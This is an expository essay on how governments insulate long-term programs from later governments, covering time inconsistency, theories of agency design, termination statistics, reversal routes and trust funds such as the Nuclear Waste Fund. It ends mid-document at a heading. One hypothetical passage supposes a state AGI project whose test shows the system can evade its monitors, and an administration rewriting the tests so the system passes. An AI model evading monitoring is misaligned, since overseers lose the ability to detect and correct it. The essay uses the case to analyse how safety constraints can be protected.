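# Protecting long-horizon public programs from changes of government

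## What political insulation is and why governments attempt it

Political insulation is any legal or organizational arrangement that makes a public program harder for later officeholders to change. For example, Congress appropriated money for US public broadcasting two years ahead to stop politicians from using the budget to influence what went on air. In July 2025, however, Congress cancelled the money it had appropriated in advance.

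Insulation guards against political turnover, meaning a change in who controls the executive or the legislature, and the change of priorities that follows. A US program that takes thirty years to finish will span at least seven presidential elections and fifteen congressional ones. Rubin's *Hyperdepoliticization* (2012) traces concern about turnover to 1800, when the Federalists handed power to the Jeffersonians, and finds it again when the federal government began to control railroad rates and quickly moved to insulate the agency in charge. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* places agencies on a continuum of insulation, with none fully insulated, and treats the power to fire commissioners as one dimension among several.

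Governments mostly want insulation so that people will believe their promises. A credible commitment is a promise others can rely on because breaking it later would be difficult or damaging. Engineers choose careers, companies build factories and foreign governments share data partly based on what they expect the government to do in ten years. If they expect it to change its mind, many will stay away, and the program will suffer before any government has changed it.

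### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Governments can break promises even when politicians are neither short-sighted nor dishonest, as the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In their example, society would be better off with no houses on a flood plain, and the government announces that it will never build levees there.

Suppose families would gain 60 from living by the river, a levee would cost taxpayers 100, and floods would do 150 of damage to unprotected houses. If families believe the government's announcement that it won't build a levee, nobody builds a house there and the total is 0. If they build anyway, the government can keep its word, which leaves society at 60 − 150 = −90, or build the levee, which leaves society at 60 − 100 = −40. Once the houses are there, the government is right to build the levee, and it does.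 Families can predict this, so they build, and society ends up at −40 instead of 0.

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but will no longer be the best one to carry out later. Patents are one example. A government wants inventors to expect protection, but once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it.

The mathematics is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policy in two periods, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each, and S the welfare of society. People choose x₁ partly on their forecast of π₂. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as settled, so it chooses π₂ to satisfy

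∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A government that could fix π₂ at the start would add another term to the left-hand side, for the effect of the forecast on people's earlier behavior:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The two choices are the same only if this extra term is zero, either because people ignore the forecast or because their first-period actions don't affect welfare. In the flood-plain example, the term represents the effect of the houses people build because of the forecast.

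Kydland and Prescott state explicitly that myopia does not cause the problem, since their policymaker considers the whole future at every step. The problem arises because no mechanism makes a future policymaker care about the effect of today's expectations on today's decisions. It does not require a divided society either. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even where all households are identical.

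The best-known form of political insulation is the independent central bank. Alasdair Roberts argues in *Lockbox Government* (Government Executive, 2000) that governments gave up control of monetary policy because they could not resist trading long-term price stability for short-term growth. He reports that Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought the same logic could extend to other parts of government.

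### Binding oneself and binding one's opponents

Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agrees on what society wants. Elections give a government another motive for binding its successors, which is to stop opponents from undoing its work. The same statute can come from self-restraint or from a wish to bind opponents, and politicians have good reason to claim self-restraint.

The right design depends on whether a government is worried about its own future temptations or only about its opponents. A government worried about its own temptations must give up control itself. One worried only about its opponents would prefer to keep the power to override the arrangement. An arrangement that its founders can waive whenever it becomes inconvenient may therefore be decent protection against turnover but useless as a credible commitment.

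Actual cases of insulation combine commitment among supporters with imposition on everyone else. In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe (2005) recounts Murray Horn's theory that legislators design agencies to reassure the interest groups that support them. The groups will offer little in return for benefits that the next legislature can take away, so legislators build an agency that later politicians will find hard to redirect. This design makes the bargain between legislators and groups credible, but it also leaves everyone else with an agency they never agreed to.

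Even the standard example of self-binding was not purely voluntary. In the seventeenth century, English kings had trouble borrowing because a sovereign could always refuse to repay. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that moving powers to Parliament and independent judges solved the problem, since lenders would trust a king whose powers were limited. Moe replies that the kings did not see it that way at the time. They fought the change, and it took a revolution to settle the matter.

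### Designing an agency for the day one loses power

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, developed a theory that the desire to bind opponents explains why American agencies are so oddly structured. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2001) quotes the main passages from his work of 1989 to 1991. Moe wrote that a group that wins power can design any agency it likes, "but it does not own what it creates." The next winners inherit the agency and may lawfully destroy it.

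So the group protects the agency in advance. It writes detailed rules into the law to leave later managers little discretion, and it staffs the agency with professionals, who tend to defend their own autonomy. It also limits political oversight, places the agency in a friendly part of the government and gives the courts a larger role. The rules that constrain opponents also constrain the founders and the staff, and Moe concluded that uncertainty leads groups to choose structures they would never choose on technical grounds. His examples include the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

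Political insulation depends on new laws being hard to pass. In the United States, a bill must clear both chambers and usually the president, and opponents can block it at each of these stages, known as veto points. Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell argued in 1994 that this difficulty also protects laws once they have passed. In a parliamentary system, where one majority controls both the legislature and the executive, the next majority can repeal the protective structure along with the program.

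Moe and Caldwell called the survival of such laws virtually guaranteed, which is too strong. In *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) lists agencies that disappeared, including the Bureau of Mines, the National Biological Survey and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science.

### Who actually insulates

Rui de Figueiredo, a political scientist at Berkeley, used a formal model to show that uncertainty about elections can drive insulation without leading democracies to insulate nearly every agency.

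In the model, two groups, A and B, compete for power in each of an endless series of periods. A wins each period with probability γ and B with probability 1 − γ, so uncertainty is greatest when γ is 0.5. The winner puts its own program in place and decides whether to scrap the other group's. A program that stands alone is worth 1 to its owner and 0 to the other group. If both programs stand, each group gets β, which is between 0 and 1. Each group values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one and spares the other's program only as long as the other has always done the same.

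A group in power therefore compares getting β in every period with getting 1 today and, after that, 1 only in the periods it wins. A spares B's program if β is at least 1 − δ(1 − γ), and B spares A's if β is at least 1 − δγ. With δ at 0.9 and evenly matched groups, both thresholds are 0.55. If A wins nine times in ten, its threshold rises to 0.91, and the truce will usually fail because A has little to fear from retaliation. Close elections therefore make mutual restraint easier to sustain, which is the opposite of what Moe's account would suggest.

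De Figueiredo then lets each group insulate its program when it first takes power. Insulation makes the program permanent but reduces its value to a fraction α of what it would otherwise be. Suppose α is 0.5, and ignore discounting and the other group's program. A group that expects to govern one period in ten will insulate, because it prefers a half-strength program all of the time to a full-strength program a tenth of the time. A group that expects to govern nine periods in ten will not, because a full-strength program nine-tenths of the time is worth more to it. Both groups will insulate if α is close enough to 1, and neither will if α is close enough to 0.

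In the published version of his article, de Figueiredo (2002) concludes that in systems with many veto points, such as the American one, only electorally weak groups will insulate their policies. He adds that the conditions necessary for insulation are rare, so electoral competition cannot be a primary cause of bureaucratic inefficiency.

When Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927, almost everyone with an interest in radio wanted regulation and the broadcasters expected no serious opponents, so the law gave the commission wide discretion and little protection. Tariff rates, by contrast, tended to rise and fall with the party in power. Republicans controlled both chambers in eighteen of the thirty Congresses from 1871 to 1931, and Democrats in five. In 1934 the Democrats, back in power, moved much of the authority over tariffs from Congress to the president, hoping that lower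 rates would last.

This is modest support. De Figueiredo calls the cases stylized, and the basic model treats insulation as permanent, which no real device is. Political scientists also disagree about how to measure electoral uncertainty and insulation, a problem that *Strategic Delegation* tries to address through an experiment with US state legislators. Still, the result suggests that heavy insulation may be a sign that the founders expected to lose power, so the most heavily protected programs may also have the most determined enemies. If so, comparing their survival with that of ordinary programs will make insulation look weaker than it is.

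### What a later Congress can undo

US programs usually need two kinds of law. An authorization creates or continues a program, defines its purpose and may include a recommended spending level. An appropriation lets an agency commit public money for a stated purpose and period. Without an appropriation, the government has permission to run an authorized program but usually no money to do it.

Suppose Congress authorizes up to $500 million for a telescope and appropriates $100 million this year. The appropriation gives the agency budget authority, the legal power to commit that sum. The agency then signs an $80 million contract with a builder, which creates an obligation, a binding commitment of appropriated money. When the builder delivers the mirror, the Treasury makes a $30 million payment, called an outlay.

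A new government cannot recover the $30 million already spent. The builder has a legal claim to be paid for work under the rest of the contract, though the government can usually end the contract early and pay what it owes. The remaining $20 million is the easiest to cut. Congress can cancel it through a rescission, a law that takes back money already appropriated. The executive may also try to refuse or delay spending it, which is called impoundment.

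Moe's veto points can protect a program's authorization but endanger its annual funding. An authorization without an end date stays in force until legislators repeal it, so deadlock preserves it. Annual appropriations expire, however, and deadlock can prevent legislators from renewing them. The Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995 because Congress stopped funding it, although Congress never repealed the law that created it.

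The underlying rule is that one legislature cannot bind the next. A later Congress can amend or repeal any statute, even a statute containing the words "this section may not be repealed." Chief Justice John Marshall accepted this principle for general legislation in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), but held that a legislature that repealed a land grant could not take the land back from people who had already bought it. Contracts and other private rights can therefore outlast the majority that created them, at least as claims to compensation.

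According to Government Executive, the Clinton administration's 1999 plan to protect Social Security and Medicare would have set aside $3 trillion over fifteen years and shaped the spending of the next seven Congresses, any of which could have repealed it. Ordinary legislation can make reversal slower, harder or more embarrassing, but it cannot forbid it. Whether a democracy should want even that much insulation is disputed, though *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Stephenson 2008) argues that moderate insulation can bring agencies closer to what majorities want.

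### Six devices and a hard case

Governments have relied on six main devices:

- A dedicated trust fund credits the proceeds of particular taxes, fees or transfers to an account that the law reserves for one purpose.
- Multi-year and advance appropriations give an agency money that it can commit over several years, or that first becomes available in a later year.
- A statutory duty requires an agency to do something, so that officials who want to stop must change the law or risk breaking it.
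- An independent board with staggered terms spreads authority over several members whose terms end in different years, often with for-cause removal protection, a rule that the president may dismiss them only for stated faults and not for policy disagreement.
- A contractor-operated laboratory is one that the government owns or funds and a university, company or nonprofit runs under contract, so that most of its staff are not government employees.
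- A treaty turns a domestic policy into an obligation to other states, which can object or retaliate if a later government abandons it.

Governments might use these devices in a state AGI project, a government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Such a project might adopt safety commitments, which are rules that require it to test, report, restrict or stop its work when stated risks appear. A promise to stop is easy to make, but by the time a test goes badly, the system may be almost finished, a rival state may be close behind, and the officials who must decide may belong to a party that never liked the rule. Even the officials who wrote the rule might by then prefer to continue.

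## Working out how a program could be undone

Before choosing a way to protect a program, a designer needs to list which parts of it have to survive a change of government, because officials can change several of them separately. A program has a legal existence (as an agency or an authorization), a direction (what its staff are trying to achieve and how), and money. It usually also works under constraints, such as a duty to publish results or to halt dangerous work.

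A government can remove one of these and leave the rest alone. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* notes that in 1999 the United States moved the functions of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department. This left arms control without its own agency.

For a state AGI project, the list might include the tests required before each stage of work, an official's authority to order a halt, and the testers' budget. Whether the project itself must survive is a separate question, and some people who care most about the tests might be glad to see it close.

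### When protection keeps a dangerous project going

Suppose Congress wants such a project to outlast hostile presidents. It appropriates ten years of funding, protects the director from removal without cause, and creates a statutory duty to deliver a working system. Under the contract, the government must pay the builder heavy compensation if it cancels. In the sixth year, a test shows that the system can evade its monitors, and the president wants to stop the project.

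The director disagrees, which is not grounds for dismissal. The statute requires the work to continue, the money is already available, and cancellation would cost billions. All four protections are working as Congress intended, but they obstruct a president who thinks the project is dangerous as much as one who dislikes it because the other party started it.

Suppose a different president likes the project but finds the tests inconvenient. The administration keeps the director, the money and the contract, but rewrites the tests so that the system passes. The project's protections would not prevent this. To outsiders, insulation would seem to have worked, because the project had survived a change of government intact.

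A designer who wants the constraint to last therefore has to protect it separately, and may want to leave the project fairly easy to stop. The default when nobody acts matters a lot. If a safety board *may* order a halt, the project continues when the board has no members. If the board must certify the test results before each stage can begin, the project can't move to the next stage while the board is empty. The second rule is safer, but opponents can end the project by never filling the seats, and a government in a hurry has a strong reason to repeal the rule.

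### Nine routes of reversal

The table covers the main routes of reversal, or ways of undoing a program, in the United States. Reinterpretation means reading an existing law or rule in a new way, and neglect means keeping a program legally in place while its staff leave and its equipment ages. The speeds in the table are approximate.

| Route | Who can use it | Votes needed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
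| Repeal | Congress and the president | A House majority, usually 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature; two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto | Months to years |
| Non-appropriation | Congress | None to let funding lapse; a majority in either chamber can refuse a bill that includes the program | When current funding ends, often within a year |
| Rescission | Congress, often at the president's request | Simple majorities in both chambers under the special procedure for presidential requests | Weeks to months |
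| Impoundment | The president and the budget office | None, though its legality is contested | Days |
| Dismissal | The president or a department head | None, though a statute may require a stated fault | Same day |
| Reorganization | Congress, or the executive for units it created itself | A new statute if a statute created the agency; otherwise none | Weeks to years |
| Reinterpretation | Agency leaders and government lawyers | None, though courts may review the result | Days for guidance, often a year or more for a formal rule |
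| Vacancy | The president, by not nominating; the Senate, by not confirming | None | Months, as terms end |
| Neglect | Agency managers, budget officials and congressional overseers | None | Years |

Moe's veto points protect a program mainly against repeal, and against reorganization that would require changing a statute. Most other ways to undo a program need no new law, and in a parliamentary system even repeal is fairly quick.

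Opponents can also combine routes. An administration might dismiss a program's head, leave the post empty for two years, and then cite the program's poor results as a reason to stop funding it. A designer should therefore go through the list as a determined opponent would, once for the program and again for each constraint on it.

### How often agencies die

Political scientists used to assume that government agencies almost never die. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, made an early attempt to test this by comparing the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. By 1973, 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared, according to Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*. But Kaufman's method favored survivors, as he admitted. An agency created in 1933 and closed in 1943 would have appeared in neither year's list. He also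 looked only at executive departments, where agencies may be unusually safe.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached a very different answer. He used the United States Government Manual, an official directory with an appendix of agencies that had ended since 1933, to trace 426 agencies created from 1946 onward. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. The article gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure printed in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

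Lewis also estimated how politics changed the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency will end in a given year if it has survived until then. The hazard was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided, and about two and a half times as high in wartime. Agencies created by statute had about half the hazard of those created by executive action.

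Agencies faced the highest hazard of termination when unified control swung from one party to the other. Lewis put the increase at 236% by adding percentages, but hazards multiply in his type of model. His published coefficients imply a hazard almost five times as high as for an agency under divided government with its founding party still in charge. He calculated that agencies facing the full swing were about 20% less likely to survive ten years.

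These numbers depend heavily on what counts as the death of an agency. Libgober (2020) considers this the key difficulty in the debate, since an agency may disappear as a legal entity while its former staff do the same work under another name. Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its personnel stayed. By that standard the Interstate Commerce Commission died in 1995, although Congress created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out its remaining functions. The Bureau of Mines ended less ambiguously the same year, when a new Republican majority denied it an appropriation and dismantled it within three months, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs.

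His data also leave out research institutions and multilateral agencies. He names the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, among the exclusions. The study is therefore poor evidence on contractor-operated laboratories and treaty bodies.

Lewis saw that his result posed a problem for Moe's theory. If politicians can close agencies this often, designing an agency carefully may achieve little. He suggested that detailed statutes, procedures or budgetary devices might protect a policy better. In later work, however, he found that some structural features did help. Boin and colleagues report that agencies outside existing departments, with fixed terms for their leaders and party limits on appointments, had a significantly lower risk of being closed.

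Boin and colleagues tested the idea on 63 organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Those created by law lasted 37 years on average, while the others lasted 23. The eight that began by executive or departmental order averaged less than nine years. They concluded that design affects survival, but that its effects change as an organization ages, so the ability to adapt matters too.

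Of the New Deal organizations that ended, 83% did so while the Democrats, the party that had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. Some were emergency relief agencies or had expiry dates, so their ending did not always mean that the party had turned against them. Still, safeguards against only the opposing party would not have covered most of the terminations.

### When the danger is greatest

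In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that an agency's risk of termination started low, rose to a peak and then declined. They reanalyzed Lewis's data without the temporary agencies, which left 398 agencies and 227 terminations. The pattern fit neither the usual view, that an agency is most at risk right after its creation and becomes safer as it gains allies, nor Moe's theory, which suggests that an agency should be safest while the coalition that designed it is still in power.

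They explain this by saying that politicians learn about an agency over time. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait for evidence that it is failing or disobeying them. That evidence arrives only occasionally, through events such as a scandal or an accident, and few agencies accumulate enough of it to justify closure in their first year or two. Agencies that last a long time have mostly given politicians little reason to close them.

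Their model also predicted that large budget deficits would protect agencies, because closing one requires upfront spending on severance, relocation and the transfer of its duties. The data mostly supported this, although the effect was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis. The timing of the peak is less certain, because the article puts it at five years after creation in the abstract and twelve in the conclusion. A cautious designer would plan for the whole period from year five to year twelve, when the founders may well have left office.

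Carpenter and Lewis counted only formal terminations. They left out agencies that still existed in law after budget cuts had made them ineffective, reasoning that such cases were rare and often led to formal closure anyway. That may be reasonable for agencies, but it is less so for constraints, which officials can abandon by reinterpreting them, leaving posts vacant or neglecting them, without formally ending them.

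Programs seem to be more durable than agencies. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that termination and restructuring of federal programs were both common. It argues that Congress is most likely to end, cut or transform a program when its partisan makeup differs substantially from when the program was enacted. According to the Niskanen Center's account of the study, a program in its first ten years has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing form, but only a 1% chance of being terminated outright. About 15% of programs end within twenty years.

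Lewis's 251 terminations occurred over 6,550 agency-years, an average of just under 4% a year. The two studies cover different populations, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a program is several times more likely to change form than to disappear. This fits the common observation that an agency's programs often move elsewhere when it closes.

### A survival calculation

Small annual risks add up over the life of a long program. Suppose a program has a 5% chance of termination in an ordinary year and a 15% chance in the first year after a change of party. Over twelve years with two changes, it must get through ten ordinary years and two dangerous ones. Its chance of surviving is

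0.95¹⁰ × 0.85² ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

If some form of insulation halves both hazards, the chance becomes

0.975¹⁰ × 0.925² ≈ 0.66, or 66%.

Lewis found that agencies created by statute had roughly half the hazard of those created by executive action. A statute alone may not halve a program's hazard, since programs that can get through Congress probably had stronger support to begin with.

With the same hazards, a program has a 12% chance of surviving thirty years and five changes of party. Halving both hazards raises that chance to 36%, so even with a very good device, the program will probably still be ended within that time.

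Over the original twelve years, ordinary years add more to the total risk than years after a change of party. Halving only the hazard after a change of party raises survival from 43% to 51%, while halving only the ordinary hazard raises it to 56%. Each year after a change of party is three times as risky, but there are five times as many ordinary years. In an ordinary year, a program can still be ended by a scandal, a war or its founders' loss of interest.

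The inputs are illustrative, and the calculation does not account for how risk changes with a program's age. Compared with the figures for federal programs, 5% is too high for outright termination but about right for termination or a change of form. If the hazards of termination alone were 1% and 3%, the program would have an 85% chance of still existing after twelve years. That is fairly reassuring for someone who cares only whether the program exists, but anyone who cares about a particular constraint has reason to worry about the 43% figure. The constraint's chance of surviving may be even lower, since these studies do not count constraints that officials quietly stopped enforcing.

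### Supporters who will defend it

A program is also safer when people would lose something if it ended. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik examined reforms in areas such as taxation, farm subsidies, airlines and government purchasing after they became law. He argues that the reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of interests and created new groups with a stake in the change. Political scientists call this positive feedback, because the policy builds the support that keeps it in place.

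The government purchasing reforms of the 1990s lasted only in part, and Patashnik attributes this to the survival of the old interests. Kelman, who helped lead the reforms, discusses this verdict in *How to sustain reforms* (2008) and found it hard to disagree with any of it. Airline deregulation had bankrupted businesses that depended on the old rules, but the purchasing reforms left the lawyers who handled protests over government contracts in business. Members of Congress also still had more to gain from exposing scandals than from encouraging officials to take risks. Some of the changes lasted, but the new culture that the reformers wanted never took hold.

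Beneficiaries have to feel the benefit early enough to defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer write that Lyndon Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilize to protect Medicare, the public health insurance program for people over 65, and they judge Medicare a tremendous political success. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare but required the elderly to pay premiums immediately for benefits that would come later. They protested, and Congress repealed the law (IBM Center for The Business of Government). In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain that policy analysts usually ask whether a proposal can pass and rarely ask whether it will build or undermine its own support afterward.

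Safety constraints do not easily build political support. When a project is halted in time to prevent an accident, the people who would have been harmed never learn that they benefited, while the engineers, contractors and local politicians who lose from the halt know what they have lost. A large constituency for a state AGI project could therefore come to oppose its safety commitments.

A designer could try to give some groups a reason to defend the constraint. Independent testers would have jobs and budgets to protect, and private companies under the same rule would resent an exemption for a government competitor. These groups would also have interests other than safety. Testers may want more testing than the risk justifies, and companies may care more about slowing a rival than about whether its system is dangerous.

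## Dedicated trust funds

A program can gain defenders by having its future beneficiaries pay into it. When Congress created Social Security, the US public pension system, Franklin Roosevelt insisted that workers contribute through a payroll tax so that they would feel entitled to their pensions. With those taxes in place, he reportedly said, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, repeats the remark in its account of federal trust funds and reports that about 40% of federal spending in 2012 went through such funds.

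Social Security has survived every change of government since 1935. The Nuclear Waste Fund also collected money from the people it was meant to serve, and it holds more than $51 billion, but the disposal program it was set up to finance has stopped. One reason for the difference is that far more voters would notice a missed Social Security payment. Another is that Social Security can pay benefits without an annual appropriation, while spending from the Nuclear Waste Fund requires Congress to appropriate the money.

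### From the fee to the spending

Suppose Congress charges airline passengers a fee to pay for runways. In the first year the fee raises $100 million and the runways cost $60 million. The Treasury credits the runway account with the $100 million and pays the builders. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a budget policy group, the Treasury spends surpluses like this $40 million on other programs and credits the account with special Treasury securities, which earn interest but which nobody can trade.

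Some years later, the government needs the $40 million for the runways. The Treasury redeems the securities, and to find the cash the government must raise taxes, cut other spending or borrow from the public. The balance is therefore a claim on future revenue, and spending it adds to that year's deficit just as any other spending does. Almost all federal trust funds must hold government securities. The Railroad Retirement fund, which may buy shares, is an exception.

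An agency also needs legal permission to spend a trust fund's balance. Some laws grant that permission permanently, so the agency can pay out whatever the fund holds without another vote. This is called mandatory spending, and it is how Social Security pays pensions. Other laws create the fund but leave Congress to release the money through annual appropriations, which is called discretionary spending. The Nuclear Waste Fund works this way. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds* (2020) found that nearly 98% of spending from trust funds and similar accounts was mandatory.

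A federal trust fund gives its beneficiaries less legal protection than a private trust. In a private trust, a trustee has a legal duty to manage the assets for the beneficiaries. The federal government owns the assets of its trust funds, owes the beneficiaries no such duty, and can change the taxes, the payments or even the purpose by changing the law. GAO's *Federal Trust and Other Earmarked Funds* (2001) gives two examples of how arbitrary the label is. The Nuclear Waste Fund is technically a "special fund" because Congress left the word "trust" out of its statute. The Violent Crime Reduction Trust Fund had the word in its name, but the budget office refused to classify it as a trust fund because it contained ordinary appropriations and no dedicated receipts.

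The government manages some money that it doesn't own, including federal employees' retirement savings in the Thrift Savings Fund and funds that belong to Indian tribes. The federal budget excludes both for this reason. A later Congress could change the management rules, but it would have to take other people's property to spend the money on something else.

### When a fund binds

In *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000), Patashnik treats trust funds as attempts by one Congress to bind the next. He argues that some bind more tightly than others largely because of reciprocity. When people pay a dedicated tax in return for a promised benefit, and plan their lives around it, politicians who cut the benefit appear to be breaking a deal.

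People have little reason to support a trust fund when they pay for it but others benefit. Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste sites, drew on special taxes on oil and chemical companies, which did not want to keep paying for cleanups that benefited other people. Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995 and did not restore them for about 25 years.

On this view, the protection comes from political support, and the fund only organizes that support. The Congressional Research Service quotes a blunter version: "a trust fund is only as secure as its beneficiaries are powerful." It cites General Revenue Sharing, which gave federal money to state and local governments, as an example of a fund that Congress abolished.

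GAO likewise concludes that calling something a trust fund does not in itself make the government's commitment any firmer, but it accepts that the label signals an intention, which may influence debate where beneficiaries have paid in. A trust fund is therefore likely to strengthen support that a program would have had anyway, and to do much less for a program that few people would miss.

### The Nuclear Waste Fund

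Nuclear power plants produce spent fuel that remains dangerous for thousands of years. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for burying it and made the plants' customers pay. The plants' owners signed contracts with the Department of Energy and paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour they sold. In return, the department promised to start taking the fuel by January 31, 1998.

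The fee looks tiny, but American reactors generate around 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year:

800,000,000,000 kWh × $0.001 per kWh = $800 million a year.

Actual collections were about $750 million a year, according to a House committee memo reprinted in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). The law reserved this money for nuclear waste, but the department could not spend any of it until Congress appropriated it. Each unspent dollar reduced what the Treasury had to borrow for everything else, so Congress had a mild incentive to leave the money unspent.

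Congress did release money for some years. The program has spent $11.5 billion since 1983, including $7.5 billion on Yucca Mountain in Nevada and other work toward a first repository. Congress designated the site in 2002, and the department applied for a license in 2008. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application and closed the office that ran the program. A court later ordered the nuclear regulator to resume its review. The Trump administration requested money to revive the project for fiscal years 2018, 2019 and 2020, but Congress did not approve it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law authorizes.

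The need for appropriations explains only part of this. Even with automatic spending authority, an administration that wanted to close the program could have dismantled the office and, subject to the law on impoundment, left the money unspent. In 2018, the authority would have let a president who wanted to restart the work do so without asking Congress, but the department would still have faced about 300 formal objections to the license.

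The 1982 act protects the Nuclear Waste Fund from one form of executive obstruction. The budget office normally releases appropriated money to agencies in stages, a process called apportionment, and can slow a program by holding money back. Budget records in OpenOMB's *Nuclear Waste Disposal* show that the act exempts money appropriated from the fund from this process. But the exemption only helps with money that Congress has already appropriated, and Congress now appropriates almost nothing from the fund.

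The fund has kept growing anyway. It held $51.4 billion on September 30, 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Interest and investment gains have brought in $37.3 billion since 1983, more than the $21.8 billion the plants' owners paid. Congress appropriated $12.04 million from the fund for each of 2025 and 2026, and the administration requested the same amount for 2027 in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Disposal*. At 2025 rates, the fund earns that much in a little over two days. The appropriation pays officials to manage the investments, administer the contracts and guard the unused site, among other things.

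By 2013, state utility regulators had challenged the nuclear waste fee in a federal appeals court, arguing that customers should not have to keep paying for a program that no longer existed. The court held that the Department of Energy could not collect the fee while it had no plan for the waste, and the department stopped charging it in May 2014. At the old rate, customers would have paid roughly $9 billion since then.

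The plants' owners also sued, because they had to store fuel that the government had promised to remove. The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025) lists $12.2 billion in damages paid by September 2025 and estimates that a further $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion will be paid. The total would be about as large as the fund. Taxpayers bear this cost through the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that pays claims against the government without a vote.

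Congress therefore has to act every year for the government to keep its promise, but the payments for breaking it are automatic. In fiscal year 2025, the Judgment Fund paid $1.1 billion in spent fuel claims, while the disposal program spent $22 million.

Reciprocity worked up to a point because the payers had enforceable rights. They used them to stop the fee and recover their costs, but they could not get the repository. Maine's only nuclear plant shut down in the 1990s, after its owner had paid into the fund for years. At the end of 2025, the plant's spent fuel was still in the state. Payments from Maine had by then reached $252 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025*.

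### The Finnish and Swedish funds

Finland and Sweden also charge nuclear companies for disposal, but they keep the money outside the state budget. In Sweden, the government sets a fee on each company's nuclear electricity, and a separate public agency invests the money. The companies draw on the fund for approved waste costs, and parliament does not vote on each year's spending.

The Finnish fund works more like a deposit. The companies pay for the repository as they build it, while the fund holds enough to cover the remaining work. As they finish work, their remaining liability shrinks and the fund returns money to them, so a company that stalls gets nothing back. The companies may borrow much of the balance against collateral, but they still have a financial reason to keep working that the US Treasury never had.

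Finland and Sweden have both gone further than the United States. Finland licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel in October 2026, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026). The Swedish government approved a repository at Forsmark in January 2022, and construction began three years later, but the site will not take fuel before the 2030s.

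It is hard to say how much credit the funds deserve, because in both countries the nuclear companies also own the organization that builds the repository, and the host towns agreed to take it. Nevada, by contrast, fought Yucca Mountain for decades. If Congress had given the American fund automatic spending authority in 1982, the money might only have paid for a longer fight. But the Nordic arrangement did prevent legislatures from ending the work by leaving it out of a yearly budget.

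### A fund that ran short and a fund that others raided

Unlike the Nuclear Waste Fund, which has money it cannot spend, the Highway Trust Fund does not collect enough to cover its spending. Federal fuel taxes supply most of its income, and Congress has kept the gasoline tax at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, although construction costs have risen and newer cars burn less fuel. Since 2008 Congress has covered the gap with transfers from general revenue, including $118 billion under the 2021 infrastructure law. The Peterson Foundation expects the fund's highway and mass transit accounts to both run out in 2028 unless the law changes.

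The highway program has survived because states, builders and drivers want it, not because of its dedicated income. Its funding is now only partly dedicated, since general revenue also supports it and people who never drive help pay for roads. This is common among dedicated funds, and 11 of the 13 that GAO examined in 2020 had recently received general revenue.

A dedicated fund can also endanger the program it finances, because most trust funds cannot commit more than they hold. Social Security's retirement fund is on course to run out in 2032, and benefits would then fall automatically by 22% under the law. This deadline, which an ordinary program does not have, may force Congress to find more money, as has happened before, but it also forces Congress to reopen the program.

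The Prevention and Public Health Fund failed in another way. Congress created it in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to pay for work such as vaccination and disease surveillance, with automatic appropriations that were to reach $2 billion a year. No tax or fee financed it. In 2012 Congress cut its future funding by $6.25 billion to help pay for postponing a reduction in Medicare's payments to doctors. In 2016 it cut another $3.5 billion to offset the cost of a medical research law.

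The automatic appropriations made the fund an attractive target for cuts. Under congressional budget rules, a law that cancels spending promised for future years counts as a saving, which legislators can use to pay for something else. A program funded by annual appropriations has no 2020 money to cancel in 2012. The fund had promised future spending but no payers behind it, so later Congresses could cut it for savings, and few voters knew they had lost anything.

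### Spending that nobody compares

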